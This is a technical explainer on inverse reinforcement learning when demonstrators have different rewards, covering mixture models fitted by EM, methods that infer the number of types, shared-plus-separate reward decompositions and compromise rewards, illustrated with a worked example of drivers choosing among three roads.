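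The chi-squared distribution is also a poor approximation when groups are small. For example, if a driver took F on all five trips, the best-fitting preference for F is infinite. Shuffling the group labels and refitting many times shows how large the statistic gets by chance, without relying on that distribution.

Zurcher's case also shows that a missing feature can make one demonstrator look like several. One man made all the decisions, so a difference between the groups can't come from disagreement between demonstrators. If the costs really differ between groups, the missing feature is the bus model, and a single reward that includes it would describe his decisions.

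Rust also tested whether last month's decision helps to predict this month's. His model implies that it shouldn't, given a bus's present mileage. It did help for the newer buses (p = 0.004), though not clearly for the 1975 group (p = 0.15). Rust suggests that lasting, unobserved differences among the newer buses may be the reason. A significant effect of the last choice can therefore look like habit but come from persistent types or persistent missing features.

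### Same goal, different skill

Suppose careful drivers take F on 49 of 50 trips and careless drivers take it on 37 of 50. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 13.9 with one degree of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.0002. The two groups' weights differ, but both groups prefer F, so a planner that sends everyone down F serves both.

A fairer comparison allows for differences in reliability by giving group g the weights βg × w, where w is shared and βg is a positive number that is larger for more consistent drivers. If separate weights fit no better than this, unequal reliability is enough to explain the difference between the groups. On the two roads, it can explain why one group prefers F less strongly than another, but not why one group prefers S while another prefers F.

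In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) add a second kind of imperfection. In their model, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the weights w + εᵢ with reliability βᵢ, where w is the true reward and εᵢ is the demonstrator's error about it. They prove that pooled maximum-entropy IRL cannot outperform the demonstrators' average under the true reward, because it matches their average features. In a simulated grid with five imperfect demonstrators, IRLEED outperformed pooled maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average over many combinations of error and reliability.

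The demonstrators in that grid all had perturbed versions of one true reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a reward exists. Fitting the model can't test it either. With βᵢ fixed at 1, the two types of driver fit perfectly if w is (2, 2) and the errors are (2, −2) and (−2, 2). They fit equally well if w is zero and each error is the driver's entire reward, a possibility Beliaev and Pedarsani point out. To discourage that solution, they penalise the squares of the errors. In the road example, the penalty selects the compromise reward, w = (2, 2), and each driver's departure from it is treated as a mistake.

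Kim and colleagues keep every reward under which each demonstrator is nearly optimal. They also assume that the demonstrators share a true reward, under which each one's shortfall is within its stated limit. The method cannot detect when this assumption is false, because the set of remaining rewards never becomes empty, however much the demonstrators disagree. It always contains a reward that is the same everywhere, since such a reward makes all behaviour optimal.

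An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how closely a lack of skill can resemble a different goal. All the demonstrators wanted to reach the same corner of a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, but each knew only one shortcut and ignored the rest. At any shortcut's entrance, one demonstrator would consistently take it and the others would consistently walk past, so repeated choices and separate fits would both suggest several rewards, even though the demonstrators shared one. With 20 demonstrators, the best policy under Kim and colleagues' fitted reward fell 0.043 short of optimal, compared with 0.550 for the maximum-entropy reward.

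Telling each of these demonstrators about the other shortcuts would probably distinguish them from people with 20 different tastes in shortcuts, but more recordings of the same kind wouldn't. Someone who hadn't known about a shortcut should start using it, whereas a type 2 driver who hears about road F has no reason to leave S.

### Does a mixture predict people it has not seen?

The most demanding test is to fit a mixture model and a single-reward model to some of the demonstrators, then compare how well each predicts the others' behavior. The learner doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The learner should hold out every demonstration from the people used for testing, because a model fitted to some of a driver's trips can predict the other trips well by capturing that driver's quirks.

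The score must treat each person's trips together. For two types with shares π₁ and π₂, a held-out driver with two trips scores

log[π₁ P₁(trip 1) P₁(trip 2) + π₂ P₂(trip 1) P₂(trip 2)]

On the three roads with m = 0.4, the mixture averages −1.38 per driver and the single reward averages −1.84. If the learner scores each trip separately and adds the results, both average −1.84, so the mixture appears no better. Scoring trips separately ignores which trips came from the same driver, and that is the only evidence that distinguishes the two models here.

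Held-out scores also avoid a problem with the likelihood-ratio test. If there is only one type, the second type's share is zero and its weights can take any value without affecting the likelihood. The test statistic then doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution, so p-values based on that distribution are unreliable for choosing the number of types.

A better score for the mixture shows that people differ persistently in a way the single reward misses. Habit, unequal skill or a missing feature, such as where each driver lives, can produce such differences even if everyone has the same reward. The mixture should therefore be compared with single-reward models that include the previous choice, a reliability for each demonstrator and whatever personal circumstances the learner can measure. If one of these models predicts new people's choices equally well, the case for several rewards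 is weak.

A two-type mixture can predict held-out drivers' choices better than a single reward even if the population doesn't have exactly two types. If drivers' preferences for speed over safety vary continuously, the mixture will still predict better, because two points describe a wide spread better than one does. Economists often model such variation with a mixed logit, in which each person's weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and stay the same across that person's choices. Comparing the mixture with a mixed logit on the same held-out drivers shows whether assuming separate groups improves prediction over assuming a continuum.

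## How to fit a separate reward to each type of demonstrator

If the recordings came with type labels, a learner could fit each type's weights separately. If it already had the weights, it could use Bayes' rule to work out which type probably made each recording. Usually it has neither the labels nor the weights, so it starts from a guess and improves its estimates of each in turn.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for data with missing labels. Their mixture model has K types, and type j has a share ρⱼ of the recordings and reward weights wⱼ. The procedure has four steps:

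1. Choose K, and start with random shares and weights.
2. For each recording i, calculate the probability zᵢⱼ that type j produced it. This probability is the type's responsibility for the recording.
3. Set each type's share to its average responsibility, and refit its weights by ordinary IRL on all the recordings, giving recording i a weight of zᵢⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

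The responsibility comes from Bayes' rule:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ P(i | wⱼ) / Σₖ ρₖ P(i | wₖ)

Step 3 needs no new theory, because the weighted log-likelihood has the same form as the ordinary one. With maximum-entropy IRL, the reward weights fitted for each type produce a policy whose expected features match that type's weighted average, so the learner still averages features, but mostly over demonstrators who want the same thing.

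### Sorting drivers on three roads

Suppose F, S and M are open with m = 0.4, the two types are equally common, and the learner has the true weights, (4, 0) for type 1 and (0, 4) for type 2. Type 1 drivers take F on 90.2% of trips and type 2 drivers on 1.7%. If a driver's only recorded trip is on F, type 1's responsibility is therefore 0.902/(0.902 + 0.017), or 0.98. For a trip on S, the responsibility is 0.02, and for a trip on M it is 0.5, because both types take M equally often.

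After this weighting, type 1's recordings are 90.2% F, 8.2% M and 1.7% S. A type 1 driver chooses them with exactly these frequencies, so the refit returns (4, 0) again. The procedure stays at the true weights once it reaches them, but it may never do so.

Suppose the fit starts from weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Type 1's responsibility for a trip on F is now 0.73. The first refit gives weights of about (8.5, 7.5) and (7.5, 8.5), and every later round gives the same weights. Each type's two weights still differ by 1, as they did at the start, and together the types match the pooled shares exactly. Any other starting difference would also persist, because single trips on one menu contain no information about types.

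If each driver makes a second trip, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the driver's two trips and calculates one responsibility for the pair. From the same start, the difference between type 1's weights then reaches the true value of 4 in five rounds.

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1's weight on speed minus its weight on safety | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

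These figures assume enough drivers for the recorded frequencies to equal their probabilities, and a starting point that is symmetrical between the types. An uneven starting point can lead to a slightly different pair of types that fits two trips per driver equally well. Ruling out that pair would require a third trip per driver.

If both types start with identical weights, every responsibility for a type equals that type's share, both refits return the pooled weights (8.6, 8.6), and later rounds don't change them. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum. Practitioners therefore usually run it from many random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

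Babeş-Vroman and colleagues calculate a responsibility for each path, so their method can treat the same person as cautious on one trip and hurried on the next. This works when a path contains many choices, but not when it is a single choice of road. The learner should group a person's recordings when that person's preferences are likely to stay the same across them.

### Puddles and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the procedure on a five-by-five grid with a start, a goal and puddles. Two demonstrators walked to the goal, but the first avoided the puddles and the second ignored them. The first provided five paths and the second seven, for a total of 12, and the learner could use up to five clusters.

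After ten rounds, the five clusters contained only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. The procedure put the unambiguous paths in the right clusters and split the ambiguous ones between clusters. For example, it gave a probability of 0.3 that one of the second demonstrator's paths came from the first, since either might have taken that path, as with a trip on M.

The extra clusters did no harm here because copies of a reward lead to the same predictions. But the problem was small, the two purposes were clear-cut, and the experimenters matched clusters to demonstrators by hand.

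The second test used a simulated highway with three lanes, an off-road strip on each side and other cars to avoid or hit. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits. One person drove in four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Off-road strip |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | avoids them | avoids it |
| Student | avoids them | doesn't mind it |
| Demolition | hits every one | avoids it |
| Nasty | hits every one | doesn't mind it |

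The learner fitted six clusters in ten rounds. It then received a new recording in the student style, calculated each cluster's responsibility for it, and planned with the clusters' rewards merged in those proportions. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues scored the resulting driving by the student's reward and compared it with driving learned from the new recording alone and from all the recordings treated as one demonstrator's. They conclude that EM made much better use of the data than either alternative and that mixing data from several demonstrators is undesirable.

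The result is convincing for styles this strongly opposed. Two of the four styles sought the collisions that the other two avoided, so a pooled reward was unlikely to work well. The published comparison uses only one of the four styles for the new driver, and one person acted out all four, so it provides less evidence about real drivers whose preferences differ by degree.

### Choosing the number of types

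EM requires the number of clusters, K, in advance. With a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of grouping data, the number of clusters can depend on the recordings. Each recording joins an existing cluster with a prior probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a prior probability proportional to a constant α. For example, with clusters of five and seven paths and α = 1, the next path has prior probabilities of 5/13 and 7/13 of joining them and 1/13 of starting a third. The learner then adjusts these probabilities by how well each cluster's reward explains the path.

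Choi and Kim applied this idea to IRL in 2012, using random sampling to explore the possible groupings. The method still requires a judgement about the number of types, because someone has to set α. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about five for 100 recordings and between seven and eight for 1,000.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines the Dirichlet process with maximum-entropy IRL in a single optimisation problem. The method spreads probability as evenly as possible over the paths within each cluster, subject to matching that cluster's features. It also minimises the entropy of the clusters' shares, which favours having few clusters.

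Arora and colleagues based their test on a visit to an onion-processing shed, where workers switched between picking up an onion to inspect it closely and rolling several to check them quickly but less accurately. They simulated a robot arm that used both techniques. Their method found two clusters in most runs but only one in a few. Its policies lost less value than those of Choi and Kim's method, and 64 recordings were enough for a very low loss. EM did much worse throughout, and Arora and colleagues suspect it stopped at local optima.

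They also measured how well the learned policies sorted 24 onions, 12 of them blemished. The demonstrator binned four blemished onions when sorting by close inspection. The new method's policy binned three, Choi and Kim's binned two, and EM's binned three plus one good onion. These differences are only an onion or two, so the value losses are better evidence.

The runs that found one cluster are a practical problem because they return the pooled fit, and the single cluster may be mistaken for evidence that all the demonstrators agree. Repeating the fit with different starts and different values of α shows whether the number of clusters is stable.

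*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which extends the approach to nonlinear rewards, reports that inferring the number of clusters works better than setting it too low or too high. Mone and Oliehoek measured the effect of a wrong number on Ess-InfoGAIL, a version of GAIL that needs a fixed number of clusters and a few labelled recordings. They scored how well the clusters matched the true behaviours, from 0 to 1.

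| Simulated robot | True behaviours | Score with 3 clusters | Score with 6 clusters | Score with 12 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

If there are too few clusters, recordings of one behaviour distort the reward for another. Adding too many makes Ess-InfoGAIL split recordings that belong together, because it has to use every cluster. The spare clusters in the puddle grid were harmless because EM made them copies of one another.

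### Sorting by behaviour first

Mone and Oliehoek argue for sorting the paths before fitting any rewards. When a method does both at once, a failure in either step can spoil the other, and it is hard to tell which went wrong. They add that Bayesian methods, which infer the number of clusters, are often too slow for robots with continuous states and actions.

CoMI-IRL trains a transformer to turn each path into a list of numbers, so that similar paths get similar lists. It links each path to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into groups, and fits a separate reward to each group. If new behaviours arrive later, it can add groups and keep the rewards it has already fitted.

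CoMI-IRL recovered the true behaviours perfectly on three of five simulated robots and scored 0.84 and 0.78 on the other two. Two of the three perfect scores were easy to get, because ordinary clustering of the raw paths also scored 1.00 there when it had the right number of clusters. The learned representation mattered more when behaviours overlapped. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the same kind of network grouping scored 0.01 on raw paths and 0.84 on the transformer's output.

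On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found 12 groups, although the demonstrations came from six policies. The extra groups reflected real differences in behaviour, since each policy produced some paths with the elbow bent one way and some with it bent the other. Mone and Oliehoek consider this an advantage because a user can choose the elbow position.

But the true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip. A reward fitted to elbow-up paths penalised elbow-down paths that were equally good. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent, the separate rewards were 0.71 from the true reward, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six clusters. Taking the higher of the paired rewards at each point reduced the distance to 0.54.

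In the obstacle example, sorting by behaviour would wrongly separate drivers who pass on the left from drivers who pass on the right, then fit opposed rewards to drivers who share the same reward. EM can also do this if it has more clusters than it needs, although a single reward with a collision feature already explains passing on either side.

With the three roads, sorting by behaviour would put all the trips on M, 8% of the total, in their own group. When m is 0.4, a linear reward can rank M first only if its weights on speed and safety are both negative, so the method would report a type of driver that doesn't exist. The group on F would include trips that type 2 drivers took by mistake, and because it contained only trips on F, its fitted weights would grow without limit. Sorting by behaviour therefore needs paths long enough to reveal the demonstrator's purpose, and a user should check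 whether the same person appears in several groups before calling the groups types.

### Sharing data between types

Fitting a separate reward to each type also leaves less data for each fit. In the Pittsburgh taxi data, a type that made 5% of the training trips would have only about 90 trips from which to estimate 22 weights. Its estimated weights on rare features would be poor, even if every trip were assigned to the correct type.

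One remedy is to fit part of the reward to everyone. Chen and colleagues write the reward for strategy i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ R̃ᵢ

where R₀ is a task reward that all demonstrators share, R̃ᵢ is a reward for that strategy alone, and αᵢ is its relative weight. Training penalises large values of R̃ᵢ, so anything that the strategies have in common tends to end up in R₀.

Suppose both types of driver also have a weight of −50 on collisions, so their weights are (4, 0, −50) and (0, 4, −50). With a penalty on squares and equal relative weights, the shared part is (2, 2, −50). Everybody's recordings then help to estimate the weight on collisions, which are rare. But the shared weights on speed and safety are the same compromise as in Beliaev and Pedarsani's model. The decomposition returns a shared part even if the drivers agree about nothing, so a planner shouldn't use R₀ alone without checking it.

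Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with 20 strategies and a hopping robot with two. The correlation between the learned and true task rewards was 0.998 on the pendulum and 0.943 on the hopper. A single reward fitted to the pooled demonstrations by adversarial IRL reached 0.51 and 0.89. Sharing also improved the strategy rewards on the pendulum, where their average correlation with the true ones was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when adversarial IRL fitted each strategy separately.

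These tests favour the method because the experimenters generated the demonstrations by adding a task reward to a strategy reward, as the model assumes. They also had ten students guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls.

In all these experiments, the learner received a label for the strategy used in each demonstration. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) calls the availability of such labels a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues suggest first inferring the labels by clustering, but errors in the labels would carry over into the rewards.

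*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) extends the decomposition to demonstrators who are also unskilled. Its method, REPRESENT, fits an initial reward and policy to each strategy, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy, and fits a smooth curve to the resulting decline in performance. It then fits the shared and separate rewards to these curves. The learner can extrapolate from worse behaviour to better, and so outperform the demonstrators.

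They tested pooling directly by running self-supervised reward regression, an existing method for unskilled demonstrators, on two strategies together and on each alone. The table gives the correlation between each learned reward and the true task reward.

| Simulated robot | Existing method, pooled | Existing method, strategy 1 | Existing method, strategy 2 | REPRESENT, shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
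| Hopper | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Double pendulum | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Pooling made the learned reward worse on all three robots, even though it gave the method more data and both strategies were for the same task. The double-pendulum figures for the pooled data and strategy 1 varied widely between runs, so the other two rows are more reliable.

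REPRESENT also requires strategy labels, and most of its tests used only two strategies. When Xue and colleagues added a third strategy to the half-cheetah test, the policy trained on the shared reward scored 2,901, down from 3,540 with two. That score was still more than twice the demonstrators' average, but these tests don't establish how well the method would handle ten strategies.

### When preferences vary by degree

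A mixture model can give a driver equal responsibilities either because the driver's type is uncertain or because neither type fits the driver. Suppose that only F and S are open, the types are at +4 and −4, and a driver who cares equally about speed and safety takes each road five times in ten trips. Each type's responsibility for this driver is 0.5, even though either type would produce such an even record only about once in 2.3 million sets of ten trips. A driver with no preference between the roads would produce it 25% of the time.

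Responsibilities measure only how well each type fits a person relative to the other types, so they can't show when no type fits. The learner should also check how probable each person's record is under the whole mixture. If many people fit badly and lie between the types, adding clusters only divides a continuous range of preferences into smaller parts.

When types are similar, it is harder to tell which type a driver belongs to. If the types' differences are +0.4 and −0.4, one trip on F raises type 1's responsibility only to 0.60. The responsibility reaches 0.98 only after the driver has taken F ten more times than S, which takes a type 1 driver about 50 trips on average. Misclassification matters less when types are this close, because the same reward fits both fairly well.

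Another option is to place each demonstrator on a continuous scale. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Diverse Experts*, learn a reward with several components, such as speed and safety, and each demonstrator's preference, meaning how much they value each component. Their method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a vector of rewards from each demonstrator and penalises differences between the vectors, so that demonstrators differ mainly in their preferences. When a path has no label, a separate network estimates the preference behind it.

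On the roads, this would allow a driver with weights (3, 1) without a third type. It could also help with new people, because the learner could reuse the reward components and estimate only each person's preferences. Yang and colleagues report that their method approaches the demonstrators' performance when every demonstration has a preference label and remains competitive when labels are few or noisy.

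Labels matter here because a change in the preferences can cancel out a change in the components. For instance, doubling the speed component and halving everyone's preference for speed leaves every total reward unchanged. This particular ambiguity disappears when the features are known in advance, as they are on the roads.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts with demonstrations from only two experts with different preferences. It generates policies for intermediate preferences and combines them in one diffusion model, which lets a user choose a preference. The method could provide a policy for the driver with weights (3, 1) even if the recordings contain only the two extremes, but it wouldn't show whether such a driver exists or how common intermediate preferences are.

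### Intentions that change within a path

All these methods assume that one reward applies to a whole path, but a driver might start a trip in a hurry and relax after learning that the meeting has moved. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, calculate responsibilities for every step instead of every path. In PRISM, a recurrent neural network uses the path so far to give each intention a probability. An intention's responsibility for a step is proportional to that probability times the probability of the recorded action under the intention's reward. As in ordinary EM, the learner then refits each reward to the steps, weighted by these responsibilities.

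The network's memory lets past events affect the switch between intentions. In one test, a simulated traveller grew more likely to abandon its goal each time it met a barrier. PRISM's error in state values was 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for the intention to abandon it. A single reward fitted by the same underlying method had errors of 2.06 and 6.74, so it described the original goal slightly better but the intention to abandon it worse.

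Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth. With three intentions, it recovered rewards for seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier switching method, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73.

The number of intentions was harder to determine. The table shows the average log-likelihood on held-out data from the labyrinth and from robot-arm demonstrations by human operators.

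| Intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

In both cases, the held-out score kept rising as intentions were added. On the robot data, Sheng and colleagues chose four intentions because with five or more, the segments became very short and reflected small adjustments of the gripper. A better held-out score therefore doesn't always mean that the learner has found another purpose. This may be because the network's input at each step includes the action taken then. If the score uses the network's output, an extra intention could raise the score by encoding that action.

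The four intentions on the robot arm were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments. These are phases of one job, and the operators may have agreed completely about how to do it. A user who wants to find types of demonstrator should compare the rewards that different people follow during the same phase.

PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions and a model of how actions change the state, so Sheng and colleagues had to sort camera images and arm movements into discrete groups. It also works only on complete recordings, so it cannot detect a change of intention as it happens.

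### Rankings in place of demonstrations

When demonstrators can answer questions, a learner can ask them to rank several options. Myers and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks one option as the favourite, with each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks again in the same way from the remaining options until none are left. Each type has its own reward weights, and the learner estimates these weights and the types' shares together without knowing who gave which ranking.

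A ranking contains information that a single choice lacks. If each driver ranks the three roads once, anonymously, with m = 0.4, the order F, M, S would make up 7% of rankings under the pooled weights (8.6, 8.6) and 38% under the two types. Asking for a second choice gives the same information as closing the driver's favourite road and observing which one they take instead.

Comparisons of two options can be insufficient because, as Myers and colleagues point out, different mixtures can produce identical results in every pairwise comparison. They prove that rankings of k options are enough to identify up to ⌊(k − 2)/2⌋! types in almost all cases, where the brackets mean rounding down. By this formula, six options are enough for two types, and eight options are enough for six. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter rankings may still help, as they do in the three-roads example.

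In a lunar-landing task, Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people with different rewards and asked each pair for 15 rankings of six paths. The typical error of a two-reward model fell as the number of rankings grew, while that of a single-reward model stayed roughly constant. The single-reward model did worst when the two people's reward weights were far apart.

The learner could also choose the questions it predicted would be most informative. In a study with 24 people, it then needed about 35% fewer rankings than with random questions to predict new answers equally well. The reduction was only about 10% in the task of placing a banana on a shelf, where 26 people took part in pairs. In the landing study, the experimenters told people which of two goals to pursue before each ranking, so it was certain from the start that there were two types.

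Rankings are useful when people can judge a movement more easily than they can perform it, as with a robot arm that has many joints. But ranking six video clips takes time, and distinguishing more types can require longer rankings. The method also requires the number of types in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and warn that each reward in the mixture may have its own ambiguity.

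## When a single compromise reward is the right choice

A learner that has fitted a separate reward to each type may still have to act on a single reward. A passenger may get into the car before giving any sign of their type, or passengers of both types may share the car. A team may also have too few recordings to separate the types. A single reward can be the best choice in each of these cases, but a pooled fit often doesn't return the right one.

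### A passenger of unknown type

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show why it was correct to merge the clusters' rewards for the new driver in their highway test. Write f(s, a) for how often a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value under type i's reward rᵢ is the sum of f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions. If the learner gives probability pᵢ to the passenger being type i, the policy's expected value is

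Σᵢ pᵢ Σ f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a)]

The bracketed expression is a reward function, so the policy with the highest expected reward is the best policy for the probability-weighted average of the types' rewards. With linear rewards, the learner averages the types' reward weights using the same probabilities.

Suppose F, S and a middle road M with m = 0.6 are open, and the passenger is type 1 with probability p. The averaged weights are (4p, 4 − 4p), so F is worth 4p, S is worth 4 − 4p and M is worth 2.4. M is the best choice when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. At p = ½, for example, the average is the compromise reward (2, 2), and F and S each have an expected reward of only 2. If the learner has seen the passenger take F once, on the earlier menu with m = 0.4, p rises to 0.98 and F is the best choice, worth 3.93.

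The sum can be moved inside the bracket only if f is the same for every type, which is true if the learner finds out nothing more about the passenger during the trip. If the passenger can object at the first junction, the car's behaviour depends on the type, and no averaged reward gives the right value to a policy that waits for the objection. Asking beforehand and then taking the passenger's favourite road gives a reward of 4, so the question is worth asking unless it reduces the passenger's reward by more than 1.6.

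### What the pooled policy is worth to each type

A learner that can't separate the types can't compute this average, but maximum-entropy IRL still gives every type a guarantee. The fitted model has the same feature expectation as the recordings, so for any weights w

w·μ(ŵ) = w·φ̄

The right-hand side is the average value of all the demonstrations, measured by w. The pooled policy therefore has exactly the same value as the average demonstration under each type's own weights. With m = 0.4, the recorded average of each feature is 0.492, so the pooled policy's value to type 1 is 4 × 0.492 = 1.97, compared with 3.74 for type 1's own policy.

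That is a loss of almost half, but the guarantee holds for every linear reward at once, including those of types that nobody has identified. It holds even when the fitted weights are as strange as (−4.6, −4.6). The same equality also sets an upper bound on performance, which gives Beliaev and Pedarsani's limit on pooled maximum-entropy IRL.

The guarantee covers only features on the learner's list, so it doesn't cover a driver's preference for scenery if scenery isn't on the list. It also does little for drivers of the less common type. If 70% of trips come from type 1, the pooled policy is worth 2.68 to type 1 and 1.26 to type 2.

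The guarantee does not hold for a greedy planner. With the same 70/30 mixture, the fitted reward ranks F first, so the planner always takes F and type 2 gets nothing. The guarantee also holds only in the training environment. When the pooled fit has the wrong sign and the slow, dangerous road opens, the pooled policy is worth about 0.05 to each type, while the drivers' own trips on that menu would average 2.04 by either type's weights.

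### Teachers who almost agree

The average demonstration is a much better standard when the demonstrators want nearly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that teacher i has reward weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* represents an underlying reward common to all teachers and ηᵢ is random noise drawn separately for each one. Each teacher follows the best policy for their own wᵢ, and the goal is to learn a policy that performs well under w*.

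Their benchmark is the uniform mixture, which picks one teacher at random at the start of a run and follows that teacher's policy throughout. They first ask how many recordings a feature-matching learner needs to do about as well. Suppose there are d features, none larger than 1 in size, w* has length at most 1, and γ is the discount factor. If the learner's feature expectation is within ε/3 of the recorded average, its value is within ε of the mixture's with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of teachers is at least

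n = 72 d log(2/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

and each recording is long enough. With ten features, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.06 million teachers, and the companion formula for length gives 103 steps each. Total reward in such a problem can't exceed 63, so an error of 1 is a demanding target, but a million teachers is still a lot. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that some applications have data on that scale, and cite an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that drew on 1.3 million people.

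In practice, far fewer recordings seem to be enough. In a simulated sailing task on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten features and the same discount factor, the policy learned from only 50 recordings of 30 steps earned nearly the same reward as the uniform mixture.

This bound holds for any set of teachers, however much they disagree, because it only compares the learner with the mixture. The assumption of like-mindedness matters for the next step, which is to show that the mixture itself is good. Write μ* for the feature expectation of the best policy under w* and μᵢ for teacher i's. Teacher i's loss under w* is

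w*·(μ* − μᵢ) = wᵢ·(μ* − μᵢ) + ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ*)

The first term on the right can't be positive, because teacher i's policy is the best for wᵢ. The loss is therefore at most the second term, which is small when the noise is small. If the noise on each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average loss is at most 2dσ/(1 − γ). This bound grows with both the number of features, d, and the size of the differences, σ.

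Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case where the dependence on d is unavoidable. One option has a single valuable feature. The other options cover every combination of the remaining features, which are worthless under w*. Each teacher's noise makes some of the worthless features slightly attractive, and one option has exactly those features. With 100 features and σ = 0.01, these small attractions add up to about 0.4 for a typical teacher. If the good option is worth 0.3, almost all the teachers choose a worthless option instead, although their weights are nearly identical.

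Real menus rarely contain an option suited to each quirk, and the simulated losses were much smaller than the bound. In the sailing task, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the mixture's reward from 14.27 to 9.84, while the bound allows a loss of 200 at σ = 0.5 and 400 at σ = 1. In a second task, a walker crosses a room of babies to fetch milk without disturbing the quiet ones, and the same change in σ lowered the reward from 3.93 to 0.39. The largest true weight in that task is 1, so the mixture lost most of its value when the noise was as large as the weights.

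More data doesn't close the gap, since a mixture of imperfect policies stays imperfect however many teachers there are. A cleverer algorithm might do better, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that they spent a long time trying to prove that one could. They ended up proving the opposite for the worst case. Their proof uses three options:

| Option | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
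| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | −δ/2 |
| c | −δ/2 | 1 |

Here δ is a positive number unrelated to the error probability above. If w* weights both features equally, a is the best option, but noise that favours either feature can make b or c better for a particular teacher. For a suitable δ and w*, each option is best for exactly a third of the teachers. The proof adds two more pairs of features, in which the three options rotate roles. If w* puts weight only on the second pair, b is best, and if it puts weight only on the third pair, c is best. In all three cases a third of the teachers choose each option, so the recordings are the same even with infinitely many teachers. Any algorithm must give one of the options a probability of a third or less, and if that option is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the uniform mixture.

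This result describes the worst case, and typical cases are much easier. Noothigattu and colleagues note that in randomly generated problems of this kind, the best option is very likely to be the most common choice. They also give a method that can beat the mixture when there is only one state. It searches for the w* that, with Gaussian noise added, would produce the recorded shares. They tested it on 500 simulated teachers with options like those in the table, σ = 1 and true weights of (1, 1). Even when the best option was the least common choice, the method found it in every run unless δ was very close to zero.

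That success depends on what the differences between teachers mean. Suppose few people choose the option with balanced features. If everyone wants a balance but errs toward one feature or the other, the learner should still give everyone the balanced option. But if half the people care only about the first feature and half only about the second, few choose the balanced option because it doesn't match what either group wants.

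The theorems don't help in the second case, because they measure loss only by w*. Suppose we treat the two types of driver as noisy versions of w* = (2, 2), as Beliaev and Pedarsani's penalised model does. On the menu with m = 0.6, the best road under w* is worth 2.4 and an even mixture of F and S is worth 2, or 83% of the best. But the drivers get 4 on the roads they choose for themselves, and the calculation omits this figure because the theory treats each driver's actual preference as an error.

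Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that widely divergent rewards may produce incoherent behaviour, and they defend the assumption of like-mindedness with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. People may share moral rules but apply them imperfectly, just as competent speakers share a grammar but make mistakes when tired or distracted. The analogy is plausible for some moral judgements but much less plausible for driving, because a driver who prefers safety to speed isn't making a mistake.

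### A compromise or a lottery

In each run, the uniform mixture follows only one teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that matching the averaged features combines people's wishes much better, with almost the same guarantee. On the roads, a compromise beats a lottery only if the middle option is good enough.

| Choice | Worth to type 1 | Worth to type 2 | Average, equal numbers | Average, 70% type 1 |
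|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| A fair coin between F and S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M with m = 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| M with m = 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Both types should prefer the compromise when m is above ½ and the coin when m is below ½. The coin gives each type 2.0, while the compromise gives each type 2.4 at m = 0.6 but only 1.6 at m = 0.4.

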